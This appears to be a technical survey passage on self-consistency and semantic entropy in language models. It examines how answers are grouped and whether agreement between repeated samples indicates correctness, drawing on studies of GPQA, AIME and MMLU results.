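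A language model can do the extraction instead. In *LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal reasoning, the extraction was accurate for 98–99% of 100 checked responses. In the one clear failure, part of the answer changed midway through the response and the extractor missed the change.

### What to do with unreadable answers

Suppose a model answers a four-option question ten times. Six responses choose A, two choose B, and two contain no answer that the software can read. There are at least three ways to report the agreement:

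- Dropping the unreadable responses gives 6 out of 8, or 75%.
- Keeping them as a separate outcome gives 6 out of 10, or 60%.
- Replacing each with a random option gives 65% on average.

Studies handle unreadable responses differently. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excludes them from its accuracy figures, while *ABCD* (2026) replaces each one with a random answer. Chejarla's system records them as a separate outcome and never acts on that outcome automatically.

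Dropping the responses that the software fails on is the riskiest choice when the aim is to measure stability, because they are not a random selection. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, the software failed on 1.3% of responses, and in 47% of those failures the model had given several contradictory answers. Contradictory answers are a sign of instability, so excluding these responses makes the model look more stable. The effect is small at a failure rate of 1.3%, but at Llama-3 70B's failure rate on maths, dropping them would leave fewer than half of the runs.

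### Grouping by mutual entailment

Some answers don't reduce to a word or a number, so comparing them requires a test of meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed mutual entailment: two answers mean the same if each follows logically from the other. Their method works as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Compare each answer with one member of every existing group, using a small model trained to classify pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. The question goes in front of each answer, because "Paris" on its own isn't a statement.
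3. If there is entailment in both directions, put the answer in that group. If no group fits, start a new one.
4. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the probability is spread.

The result is the semantic entropy,

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the total probability of group c and the sum runs over all groups. It is zero when every answer has the same meaning. With n equally likely meanings, it reaches log n.

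Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the capital of France. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy of the wordings is still 0.94, but the semantic entropy is 0.33, because 90% of the probability is now on one meaning.

Many companies do not reveal their models' probabilities, in which case p(c) can be the share of samples in group c. For the five loan answers, this gives an entropy of 1.61 under exact match, 1.33 under the meaning rule and 0.67 under the recommendation rule.

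Entropy reflects how the less common answers are distributed, which agreement ignores. A 60/40 split between two answers and a 60/10/10/10/10 split among five both have 60% agreement, but their entropies are 0.67 and 1.23. Neither measure detects an error that appears in every sample. *Case study on detecting LLM hallucinations based on self-consistency across multiple responses* (Kobayashi, Fujisawa and colleagues, 2026) reports the same limitation for its checks on answers about bridge inspections.

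Entropy estimated from a small sample tends to be too low, because the sample may miss rare meanings. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found this at the usual sample size of ten. They correct for it with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. In its basic form, the estimated number of meanings is kn/(n − f), where n is the number of samples, k the number of meanings seen and f the number seen only once. For example, if ten samples contain four meanings, two of them seen only once, the estimate is five. Wrongly counting paraphrases as different meanings makes the entropy too high.

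### Wrong splits and wrong merges

Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model against 300 hand-labelled answers and found it 92.7% accurate on one question-answering test and 95.5% on another. Later studies found that such models do much worse under some conditions.

Extra detail can put answers that agree into separate groups. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, asked a model for the capital of Australia. Several samples correctly named Canberra but added different invented details about it. Because a short answer doesn't entail a longer one's extra claims, nearly every sample got its own group, and the entropy rose to its maximum although almost all the samples agreed on the capital. They fixed this by extracting a short answer first. They also found that placing the question before each answer in a fixed template lowered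 the entailment scores, even for nearly identical answers. Kuhn and colleagues considered this step necessary, but it can do harm in another implementation.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, measured such errors on 1,000 pairs of answers per test. Entailment models gave pairs of correct answers an average similarity of only 0.29 when one was much longer than the other, for instance when one named Paris in three words and the other in a full sentence. General-purpose sentence embeddings, which turn each text into a vector so that the vectors' directions can be compared, made the opposite error. They gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs that differed only in the decisive fact, such as Paris in one answer and Madrid in the other.

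When answers contain numbers or dates, the same entailment model can separate equivalent answers and merge different ones. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that entailment models frequently separated "20" from "twenty" but often merged nearby dates, such as 19 and 20 December 1988. Converting numbers to digits and dates to a single format before comparing answers avoids many of these errors.

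In *Functional Entropy* (2026), entailment models put all the sampled programs into one group for over 80% of Python and SQL tasks, so the entropy was almost useless for telling correct code from incorrect code. Grouping the programs by what they do produced a much wider range of results.

Hoche and colleagues conclude that the rule for comparing answers limits these methods more than the formula applied afterwards. They trained an encoder, which turns a question and an answer into a vector, to place correct answers to the same question close together and incorrect answers far from correct ones. Using this encoder in existing methods improved the detection of wrong answers in 120 of 126 settings. This is good evidence for their conclusion, since the formulas stayed the same.

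### Asking the model to pick the most consistent answer

In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) sample several responses, usually eight, put them into one prompt and ask the model to select the most consistent one. This method doesn't require extracting a final answer from each response, and it works even when no two answers match. For a question whose answer was a list of names, the model chose the list whose individual names appeared most often in the other responses.

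On tasks where ordinary voting is possible, Universal Self-Consistency performed about as well as voting. With Google's PaLM 2-L, it solved 90.2% of GSM8K problems, compared with 90.4% for voting and 85.7% for greedy decoding. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the responses, accuracy hardly changed.

However, accuracy on GSM8K fell when the model chose from 16 responses instead of eight, and its choice matched the vote less often. Chen and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt and the model's imperfect counting may be the causes. The method also returns a response without a vote count, so it doesn't measure how stable the answers are.

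### Comparing learned vectors

Latent Self-Consistency replaces the long prompt with a comparison of vectors. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, add six special "summary tokens" to the end of each finished response. The model processes these tokens, and the method averages their internal representations to get one vector per response. It then compares every pair of vectors and returns the response most similar to the others, giving close matches extra weight to reduce the influence of outliers.

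Only the summary tokens need training. Oh and Lee trained them on groups of responses to the same question, pulling vectors together when the final answers matched and pushing them apart when they didn't. They then compared the methods on six tests with short answers and five with long ones, using ten responses per question. The table gives average scores in percent:

| Model | Exact-match vote, short | Universal, short | Latent, short | Universal, long | Latent, long |
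|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 67.7 | 72.3 | 64.8 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.1 | 75.4 | 76.8 | 74.7 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 76.8 | 77.6 |

On short answers, Latent Self-Consistency does about as well as an ordinary vote. On long answers, where exact matching is impossible, it beats Universal Self-Consistency by less than one point. It adds at most 0.9% to the running time, compared with 7% to 18% for Universal Self-Consistency.

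The methods differ more in how often they return a member of the largest group. Latent Self-Consistency did so for 97.8% of short answers and 92.4% of long ones, compared with 88.2% and 79.6% for Universal Self-Consistency. A response picked at random would have belonged to the largest group about 85% and 76% of the time, so Universal Self-Consistency was only slightly better than chance. Oh and Lee argue that Universal Self-Consistency sometimes gains accuracy by choosing a better answer from a smaller group. That helps a user who wants a correct answer, but it is a flaw in a method meant to report what the model usually answers.

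For long answers, GPT-4.1 decided which group was the largest, so the 92.4% measures agreement with another model's grouping.

### Wording, reasons and conclusions

Loan answers 1 and 2 differ only in wording, answers 3 and 4 differ in their reasons, and answers 2 and 3 differ in their conclusions. The purpose of the answer determines which of these differences count as a change.

Differences in wording matter to a developer checking whether a software update has changed a model's output, or to an organisation that must send every customer the same text. For most other purposes, counting them as disagreements greatly exaggerates instability. In the GSM8K test under varying server load, most changes in the text did not change the final answer.

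Self-consistency is designed to compare final answers and ignore the reasons given for them, but those reasons matter when someone has to act on them or challenge them. An applicant refused a loan because of high debts may pay them off, only to be refused on the model's next run because of a small deposit. Reasons also matter when a model judges other systems, because its justifications may change while its verdict stays the same.

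The conclusion matters whenever a person or a program acts on the answer, so Chejarla's system compares only the field that the next program will use. But someone still has to decide what belongs to the conclusion, which can be difficult for medical advice. *Calibrated?* (2026) prompts a model to group medical answers that recommend the same drug or class of drug, and to separate those that recommend different drugs. These instructions conflict for ibuprofen and naproxen, which are different drugs in the same class. The prompt also doesn't mention doses. A rule that compares only the drug would count 5 mg and 50 mg of the same drug as perfect agreement.

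## Whether agreement between samples shows that an answer is right

Once someone has fixed which answers count as the same, the agreement within a vote is a single number, and many users read it as a confidence score. If 48 of 50 samples give the same answer, they accept it. If the samples split three ways, they look the answer up. The vote alone does not justify this, because voting converges on the modal answer whether that answer is right or wrong. The usual justification is an argument with four steps:

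1. A model that does not know the answer gives varied answers.
2. Wrong answers scatter, while right ones coincide.
3. Each sample is a separate piece of evidence.
4. High agreement therefore indicates that the answer is right.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this argument on 265,000 samples from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and its smaller versions, gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-4.1-nano. About half the questions came from GPQA Diamond, a version of the GPQA science test with four options per question. The rest came from AIME, a US mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

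### Models that do not know and do not vary

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, states the first assumption, that independent samples disagree when a model is unsure. But samples can all give the same wrong answer, because training can fix a false answer in a model as firmly as a true one. The same can happen when a model has a default, such as a favourite letter in multiple-choice tests, that it gives whenever nothing else points to an answer.

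Some models often repeat the same wrong answer. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked open models the same multiple-choice questions ten times each. On MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test with four options per question, Llama-3.3-70B failed 19% of the questions at a temperature of 0.3. On nearly all of these (18% of the whole test), it gave the same wrong letter at least nine times out of ten.

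However, the argument only requires that a model's answers tend to vary when it doesn't know the right one, and a smaller model in the same study shows this tendency. Llama-3-8B failed 39% of the questions, and its answers varied on about three-quarters of those. Variety is therefore a fairly good sign of ignorance in Llama-3-8B, though almost useless as a sign in the larger model. The prompt asked for the answer's letter first, so neither model could reason before answering.

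### How far wrong answers scatter

The second step is Wang and colleagues' explanation of why voting helps, which *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes as the premise of self-consistency. It is plausible for a long calculation, where slips in different lines usually give different numbers. It is less plausible when the question invites one misreading, because many chains can then make the same mistake. It is also less plausible for a question with four options, because there are only three wrong answers to choose from.

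If that objection is right, agreement should be more informative when there are more possible answers. Ding's data fit this. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed them. For gpt-4.1-mini without a chain of thought, 74% of the votes with the highest agreement were right on each test, GPQA and AIME. A single sample was right 49% of the time on GPQA and 26% on AIME, so high agreement added much more on AIME. The tests also differ in difficulty, so the number of possible answers may not be the whole explanation.

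Agreement between samples may be weaker evidence that an answer is right when the model reasons before answering, since Althoubi found that two wrong answers from the same model match more often when its reasoning mode is on.

### What repeated samples are evidence of

The third step treats samples like witnesses. Suppose five witnesses answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand and all five give the same answer, it is right with probability

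0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) = 98.6%.

Now take a model that always answers 70% of questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other 30%. Each of its samples is also right 70% of the time. Five samples for the same question always agree, but the answer they agree on is right only 70% of the time.

Given the prompt, the model's samples are statistically independent, because the random draws behind one sample don't affect the next. But they all come from the same answer distribution, shaped by the model's weights and the prompt, so any bias from training affects every sample. Drawing more samples measures that distribution more precisely but adds no information about whether its most likely answer is true.

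Zhang and colleagues show that the comparison between samples and witnesses fits real votes badly. On GPQA, about 47% of gpt-4.1's individual samples were right. If every sample on every question had had a 47% chance of being right, with errors spread evenly over the other three options, 0.6% of the 50-sample votes would have been wrong, but 52% actually were.

They then simulated a model that has a separate, fixed preference for each question and draws every sample independently from that preference. For the three OpenAI models on GPQA, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the average agreement found in the wrong votes. For five open models that they sampled themselves under one fixed prompt, it reproduced nearly all of that agreement. Samples can therefore agree strongly on a wrong answer with no link between them other than a shared preference.

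The samples in a vote also share a prompt, which can influence the answer they agree on. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of 50-sample votes by gpt-4.1-mini on the same GPQA question, with each vote using a prompt written by a different person. The two votes had different winners in 40% of the pairs. Even when one vote had at least 98% agreement, the other had a different winner 17% of the time.

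Even if samples from the same model don't count as independent evidence, their agreement may still be some evidence that an answer is right. Agreement measures how strongly the model favours an answer, and models may favour true answers more strongly than false ones because true answers have more support in their training text. The samples together would then count as one piece of evidence, however many there are.

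The strength of this evidence therefore depends on the questions. Suppose a model is sampled repeatedly on 100 questions. It always gives the right answer to 60 of them, always gives the same wrong answer to another 20, and varies its answers to the remaining 20. The samples are unanimous on 80 questions, and the answer is right for 75% of those. On a harder set of 100, the model might always be right on 20 questions, always give the same wrong answer to 20, and vary its answers to 60. The samples would then be unanimous on 40 questions, and the answer would be right for half of those. A user cannot tell from the samples which set a question belongs to.

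### Three ways to score a confidence signal

Whether agreement works as a confidence score is a question for measurement, and researchers use three measures. They are easiest to see on a small example. Suppose a model has answered five questions by voting, listed here from the highest agreement to the lowest:

| Agreement | Right? | Share of questions answered down to this row | Share of those answers that are wrong |
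|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 20% | 0% |
| 80% | Yes | 40% | 0% |
| 70% | No | 60% | 33% |
| 60% | Yes | 80% | 25% |
| 50% | No | 100% | 40% |

Calibration is how closely the score matches the share of answers that are right. With a well-calibrated score, about 80% of the answers scored at 80% are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between score and share right across groups of answers with similar scores, weighted by group size. In the example, the top three answers have an average agreement of 83% and 67% of them are right, a gap of 17 points before rounding. The bottom two average 55% and 50% of them are right, a gap of 5 points. The calibration error is therefore 12 points, or 0.12.

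AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The example has three right answers and two wrong ones, which makes six pairs. The right answer has the higher score in five of them (in the sixth, the right answer has 60% and the wrong one 70%), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A score unrelated to correctness has an AUROC of 0.5, and a lower value means that wrong answers tend to have the higher scores.

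*CALIBER* (2026) points out that a score can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If a model is right on 60 of 100 questions and reports 60% confidence every time, its calibration is perfect but its AUROC is 0.5. Halving every agreement score in the earlier example would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.83.

A risk-coverage curve shows what happens when a system answers only the questions with the highest scores. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The last two columns of the table give the points of such a curve. With a good score, the risk stays low until coverage is nearly complete. The average risk over all levels of coverage summarises the curve in one number, which is about 0.20 here. Ranking both wrong answers last would give the lowest possible average, 0.13.

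### Ding's audit

Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course collected Ding's samples. Each ran one of three comparisons: nano against mini, mini with and without a chain of thought, or mini against gpt-4.1. They drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1.0. On average, 2.5 people covered each question under each condition, which produced 5,300 votes on 394 questions.

Ding calculated the rank correlation between agreement and majority correctness, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if votes with higher agreement tend to be right more often. The correlation was positive and too strong to put down to chance in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test. It was modest, ranging from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME.

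The GPQA results show what such correlations mean for someone who trusts high agreement:

| Model | Average agreement | Votes that were right | Correlation | Votes with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 76% | 40% | 0.21 | 50% | 50% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 82% | 52% | 0.35 | 62% | 36% |
| gpt-4.1-mini with chain of thought | 79% | 58% | 0.38 | 59% | 28% |
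| gpt-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 0.20 | 77% | 48% |

The largest model, gpt-4.1, agreed with itself most but was no more accurate than mini. Its majority votes were right 48% of the time overall and 52% of the time when at least 80% of the samples agreed, so high agreement offered little reassurance. Votes below the 80% mark were right roughly a third of the time, which made low agreement a useful warning for this model. Zhang and colleagues found that even when all 50 of gpt-4.1's samples agreed, only 59% of the answers were right.

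Its calibration error on GPQA was 0.41, the highest of all the models, and its risk-coverage curve lay above those of mini with and without a chain of thought. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the AUROC of agreement on GPQA was 0.61 for gpt-4.1, 0.62 for nano and 0.68 for mini. On AIME it was 0.74, 0.82 and 0.85, respectively.

Many of the confident errors recurred when someone else ran the same question. On 28% of the GPQA questions, everyone who ran gpt-4.1 got at least 80% agreement, but no more than 30% of the samples were right. Faults in the test may explain a few of these errors. Ding notes that some GPQA questions look ambiguous or have a doubtful answer key, and a model that consistently gives the true answer to such a question counts as confidently wrong.

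Nobody in the study ran gpt-4.1 with a chain-of-thought prompt, so the 48% figure describes votes over more or less direct answers, whereas self-consistency calls for votes over sampled reasoning. In the only comparison that isolates the effect of a chain of thought, 28% of mini's high-agreement answers were still wrong with one, down from 39% without. (The 36% in the table comes from a different group that ran mini without a chain of thought.)

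The data collection had further limits. The participants may have shared code, and unreadable responses counted as wrong. Nobody recorded which version of each model was running, so a change by OpenAI could have affected the comparison. Ding therefore repeated part of it with known versions, one fixed prompt, and 48 GPQA questions with 20 samples per question. Again gpt-4.1 had higher average agreement than mini (89% against 82%), but this time both models answered 48% of the questions correctly. The gap in calibration was in the same direction as before but was too small to be conclusive with so few questions.

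### Shuffled options and a second family of models

On a multiple-choice test, a model can repeat a letter because of the option's position rather than its content. Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions, using the original order and two random orders, with 50 samples each time. The same answer text was chosen most often in all three orders for only 35% of the questions with mini and 56% with gpt-4.1. Both models also chose the last option, D, only about 15% of the time, in the original order and after shuffling, while an even split would give 25%.

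So part of the agreement on GPQA comes from the position of the answer options. Shuffling the options for every sample is a simple precaution, because a preference for one position then leads to different answers across samples.

Shuffling also lowered accuracy, from 50% to 29% for mini and from 46% to 39% for gpt-4.1. A fixed bias against D cannot easily explain the drop, because the right answers were spread equally over the four letters before shuffling. The training data may have included these public questions with the answer options in their original order. The drop may also be partly chance, since the margins of error overlap.

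Ding then tested three of Anthropic's models on 48 GPQA questions, with ten samples per question. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average agreement, 94%, and its samples agreed at least 80% of the time on 88% of the questions. Opus got 36% of those high-agreement answers wrong, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agreement also correlated less strongly with correctness for Opus (0.44) than for Sonnet (0.74). This resembles the pattern in OpenAI's models, but the evidence is weak. Sonnet's majority answer was right on 63% of the questions and Opus's on 58%, a difference of about two questions. Ding could not control the temperature and calls the check exploratory.

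The Claude models and gpt-4.1 also shared errors. When gpt-4.1 and Sonnet were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions, compared with about 5 expected from how often each model chose each letter. The same comparison with gpt-4.1 gave 10 of 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6 of 12 for Opus, though chance could explain the Opus result. Agreement between models from different companies is therefore not independent confirmation either.

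### Errors that never vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (*Too Consistent to Detect*, 2025) isolated the wrong answers that agreement between samples cannot expose. They call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the greedy response and 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all have the same meaning, and an inconsistent error otherwise. They collected both kinds from four open models on two question-answering tests, SciQ and TriviaQA, and tried to tell each kind apart from right answers.

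Semantic entropy, which measures the spread of meanings among the samples, detected inconsistent errors well but not self-consistent ones. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, its AUROC was 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, for self-consistent ones. Across all the models and both tests, the scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones.

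Part of this result follows from the definition, because Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors for their lack of variation, so no measure of variation could have found them. The score can even fall below 0.5, because some right answers vary a little and so look less certain than the errors. Two other findings are more informative.

Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors are harder to detect than inconsistent ones, even with methods that do not measure variation between samples. They trained a small classifier to recognise errors from the model's internal activations. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, its AUROC was 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.79 on self-consistent ones. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.76 on inconsistent errors and 0.63 on self-consistent ones.

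The other finding is that larger models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families made far fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Repeated sampling therefore misses a greater share of a larger model's errors. Those models are now old and the tests are short factual questions, so the trend may not carry over to current systems, but it fits the near-total stability of Llama-3.3-70B's errors on MMLU-Redux.

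A second model can help detect errors that more samples from the first model would not reveal. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Adding a probe on a second model's activations raised the AUROC for detecting Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ from 0.79 to 0.87. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) studied five models on tasks with long answers. When one model's samples all agreed, the other models disagreed with it more if it was wrong.

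The 9.6% and the 10 of 14 errors that gpt-4.1 shared with Claude Sonnet measure different things. Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had three wrong options. Tan and colleagues counted every self-consistent error of one model, including those on questions that the other answered correctly, and their questions were open-ended. A second model is a better check when a question has many possible wrong answers.

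### The case for agreement

Agreement compares well with other confidence signals, which have their own problems. On 50 GPQA questions with gpt-4.1-mini, Ding found that agreement had a correlation of 0.31 with majority correctness, compared with 0.21 for the model's stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability it gave to its own answer being true. Stated confidence had the better risk-coverage result, with an average risk of 0.30 against 0.44, but only on the 39 questions where the software could read it. With so few questions, none of these differences is reliable.

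A larger comparison favours agreement clearly. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested nine open reasoning models on maths and general questions, in 36 combinations of model and test:

| Signal | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with 100 further samples | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Probability of the generated tokens | 0.66 | 0.20 |
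| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.27 |

These results are much better than gpt-4.1's on GPQA. This may be because the models reasoned before answering and the questions were open-ended, so wrong answers could differ from one another. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) also found that reasoning improved the calibration of agreement in all 16 of its comparisons, which used models that answer questions about images. This is compatible with Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong answers coincide more, because reasoning can also make more answers right, and calibration depends on both.

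On hard questions, the link between agreement and accuracy can disappear or reverse. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on difficult science problems and grouped the votes by agreement. In the group with the highest agreement, 52.5% of a Qwen model's answers were right. A Llama model got 28.6% right in that group, a lower share than in its lowest-agreement group.

### Declining to answer when the samples disagree

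The most practical use of agreement is abstention, where a system answers only if its samples agree. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, describe a simple rule: ask ten times, give the answer if at least nine responses match, and otherwise decline. The results depend heavily on the model:

| Model and test | Temperature | Accuracy on all questions | Share answered | Accuracy on those |
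|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU-Redux | 0.3 | 59% | 53% | 81% |
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU-Redux | 1.0 | 43% | 11% | 94% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU-Redux | 0.3 | 80.5% | 98% | 81% |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, MedQA | 0.7 | 70% | 60% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, MedQA | 0.3 | 32% | 79% | 29% |

For Llama-3-8B the rule works well, but it leaves many questions unanswered. A higher temperature makes the rule stricter, because the added randomness changes the model's answers unless its preference is very strong. Llama-3.3-70B satisfies the rule on almost every question, so the rule filters out almost nothing.

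On MedQA, a test of five-option medical exam questions, Mistral-7B-Instruct was slightly less accurate on the questions it answered consistently than on the whole test. Some of the lowest MedQA figures look like measurement errors. The original Llama 7B model answered 20% of the questions consistently and got none of them right, although guessing would have got about one in five right. This is probably because unreadable responses counted as matching answers.

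Abstention improves accuracy, but it can also make results less stable, because a question near the cutoff may be answered in one run and refused in the next. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 90% of the time, and the rule requires at least nine of ten samples to match. The user then gets an answer in 74% of runs and a refusal in the other 26%, so two runs differ 39% of the time. A majority vote of ten samples on the same question would almost never change.

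Sampling ten times for every question takes a lot of compute, so Zollo and colleagues train a small predictor to estimate agreement from a single response. They train it on pairs of responses, labelled only by whether the two agree. Its calibration error was 0.08, about the same as for 100 samples, though its AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.71. Declining the questions with the lowest estimates raised accuracy on the rest more than declining questions based on token probabilities or stated confidence. They warn that the estimate, like agreement itself, will be high if a model is consistently wrong.

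One safeguard is to check first whether the model knows anything about the subject. An engineer tried this informally with four chat models and questions about the total playing time in eight sports leagues. The engineer first turned off web search and asked each model for the winning score of a past final in each league. If a model declined to answer, the engineer did not rely on its stability for that league. For the remaining leagues, the average accuracy of five repeated answers rose almost linearly with their stability.

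The safeguard is sensible, but the straight line is weaker evidence than it looks, because average accuracy and stability were both calculated from the same five answers. If four answers are correct and the fifth is off by some percentage, that error lowers both measures in a fixed ratio, so the arithmetic produces a straight line. Five identical wrong answers would break the pattern, and the check removed a few points of that kind, where a model had guessed the number of games and repeated nearly the same wrong total each time.

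## Why a model repeats the same wrong answer

A right answer can win a vote with fewer than half of the samples, as long as no single wrong answer appears as often. How often a model produces the same wrong answer depends partly on its training and on whether it reasons before it answers.

### Measuring how often wrong answers coincide

Althoubi measures this with the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the samples for one question are identical. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, the index is

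C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

If six of eight samples are wrong, the wrong answers form 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs. If five of them are 40 and one is 35, then 5 × 4 = 20 pairs match and the index is 20/30, or 0.67. In that case, 40 wins the vote with five votes to the right answer's two. If all six wrong answers differ, no pairs match, the index is 0, and the right answer wins with two votes.

The formula uses only wrong answers, and a question counts only if at least two samples are wrong. As a baseline, a model that spreads its errors evenly would have an average index of 0.33 on a question with three wrong options, 0.11 with nine, and about 0.001 on AIME, where 999 of the 1,000 possible answers are wrong.

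### The same model with reasoning on and off

Models that reason before answering usually also differ from other models in size and training, so comparing the two kinds doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Alibaba's open Qwen3 models avoid this problem because a user can switch the chain of thought on or off without changing the model's weights. Althoubi compared both modes of the 8B and 32B versions (8 and 32 billion parameters) on five tests, with eight samples per question at a temperature of 0.6, and used four other open models as a wider check. The study covers 74,944 samples from eight models, counting each Qwen3 mode as a separate model.

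The table gives the average collision index. AMC is another US mathematics competition, and MMLU-Pro is a general knowledge test with ten options per question.

| Test | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
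| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. If reasoning made no difference, all ten would rise about once in a thousand tries. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because both model sizes answered the same questions and the comparisons are therefore not fully independent. Only six of the ten rises are individually large enough to rule out chance, so the result depends on all ten being increases.

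Wrong answers still vary widely when a question has many possible answers. On AIME, two wrong answers differed at least about three-quarters of the time, even with reasoning on. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, found something similar with three open reasoning models on 150 recent contest problems. When a 16-sample vote was wrong, usually no answer appeared five or more times in eight further responses from the same model.

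A selection effect could have produced the rise in the index. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B made two or more errors on only 25 of the MATH-500 questions, compared with 117 with it off. Those 25 are presumably the hardest, and the model might tend to repeat one wrong answer on hard questions in either mode. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only the questions on which both modes made at least two errors (21 in this case). The index rose in all nine comparisons that had at least ten such questions, by a median of 0.12. The tenth comparison, AMC at 32B, had only seven. It had shown by far the largest rise in the full data, so the matched comparison is safer to quote.

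A plausible explanation for this effect of reasoning is that a longer chain of thought corrects careless slips, which vary from sample to sample, and leaves the repeated errors that follow from a mistaken premise. Althoubi's data fit this explanation but don't test it.

### Why voting did not get worse overall

Measured as a share of remaining errors, voting helped the reasoning models at least as much as the others, although it should help them less if their wrong answers coincide more. On MATH-500, moving from one sample to a vote of eight removed a quarter of the errors in both groups. The gain was only 1.1 percentage points for the four reasoning models, against 3.5 for the four others, because the reasoning models already answered about 95% of the questions correctly. On the other four tests, voting removed 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the others'.

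Reasoning also has an opposing effect. It reduces the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples are correct, which Althoubi calls the danger zone. The distribution of errors can matter only in this zone, because when most samples are right, the right answer wins regardless. In the Qwen3 models, an average of 36.9% of questions fell into the zone with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on, a reduction by a factor of about 2.7. The zone shrank in all ten comparisons, by a factor of 1.4 on GPQA with the 8B model and 6.5 on AMC with the 32B model.

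When only one to three of eight samples are right, voting may pick the right answer less often for reasoning models than for other models. In such cases, the right answer won 9.8% of the votes by reasoning models and 14.4% of the votes by the others. There were few such questions, and chance could explain the difference.

Reasoning may also make agreement a slightly worse confidence score. With reasoning switched on, the AUROC of agreement for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500, and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four tests together. The 32B model showed the same pattern overall, but switching reasoning off helped on only three of the five individual tests.

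### Weighting votes by confidence

Giving confident samples more weight did not significantly improve on a plain majority vote in Althoubi's tests of seven weighting methods. Six methods used a single signal, such as the length of the response or the probability of the answer's tokens, and the seventh used a trained combination of all six. Each method was compared with majority vote on eight models and five tests, and none of the 280 comparisons showed an improvement after a statistical correction for their number. Even before the correction, only five passed the usual 5% threshold, while up to 14 would be expected by chance.

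The significance tests had little power to detect a difference because weighting changed the winning answer in only 1.5% of cases. For the same reason, weighting could not have raised accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points. When it did change the winning answer, the new answer was right 56.3% of the time.

Weighting the votes can't help if no sample contains the right answer. In Ma and Zhang's experiment, when the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 samples only 43% of the time.

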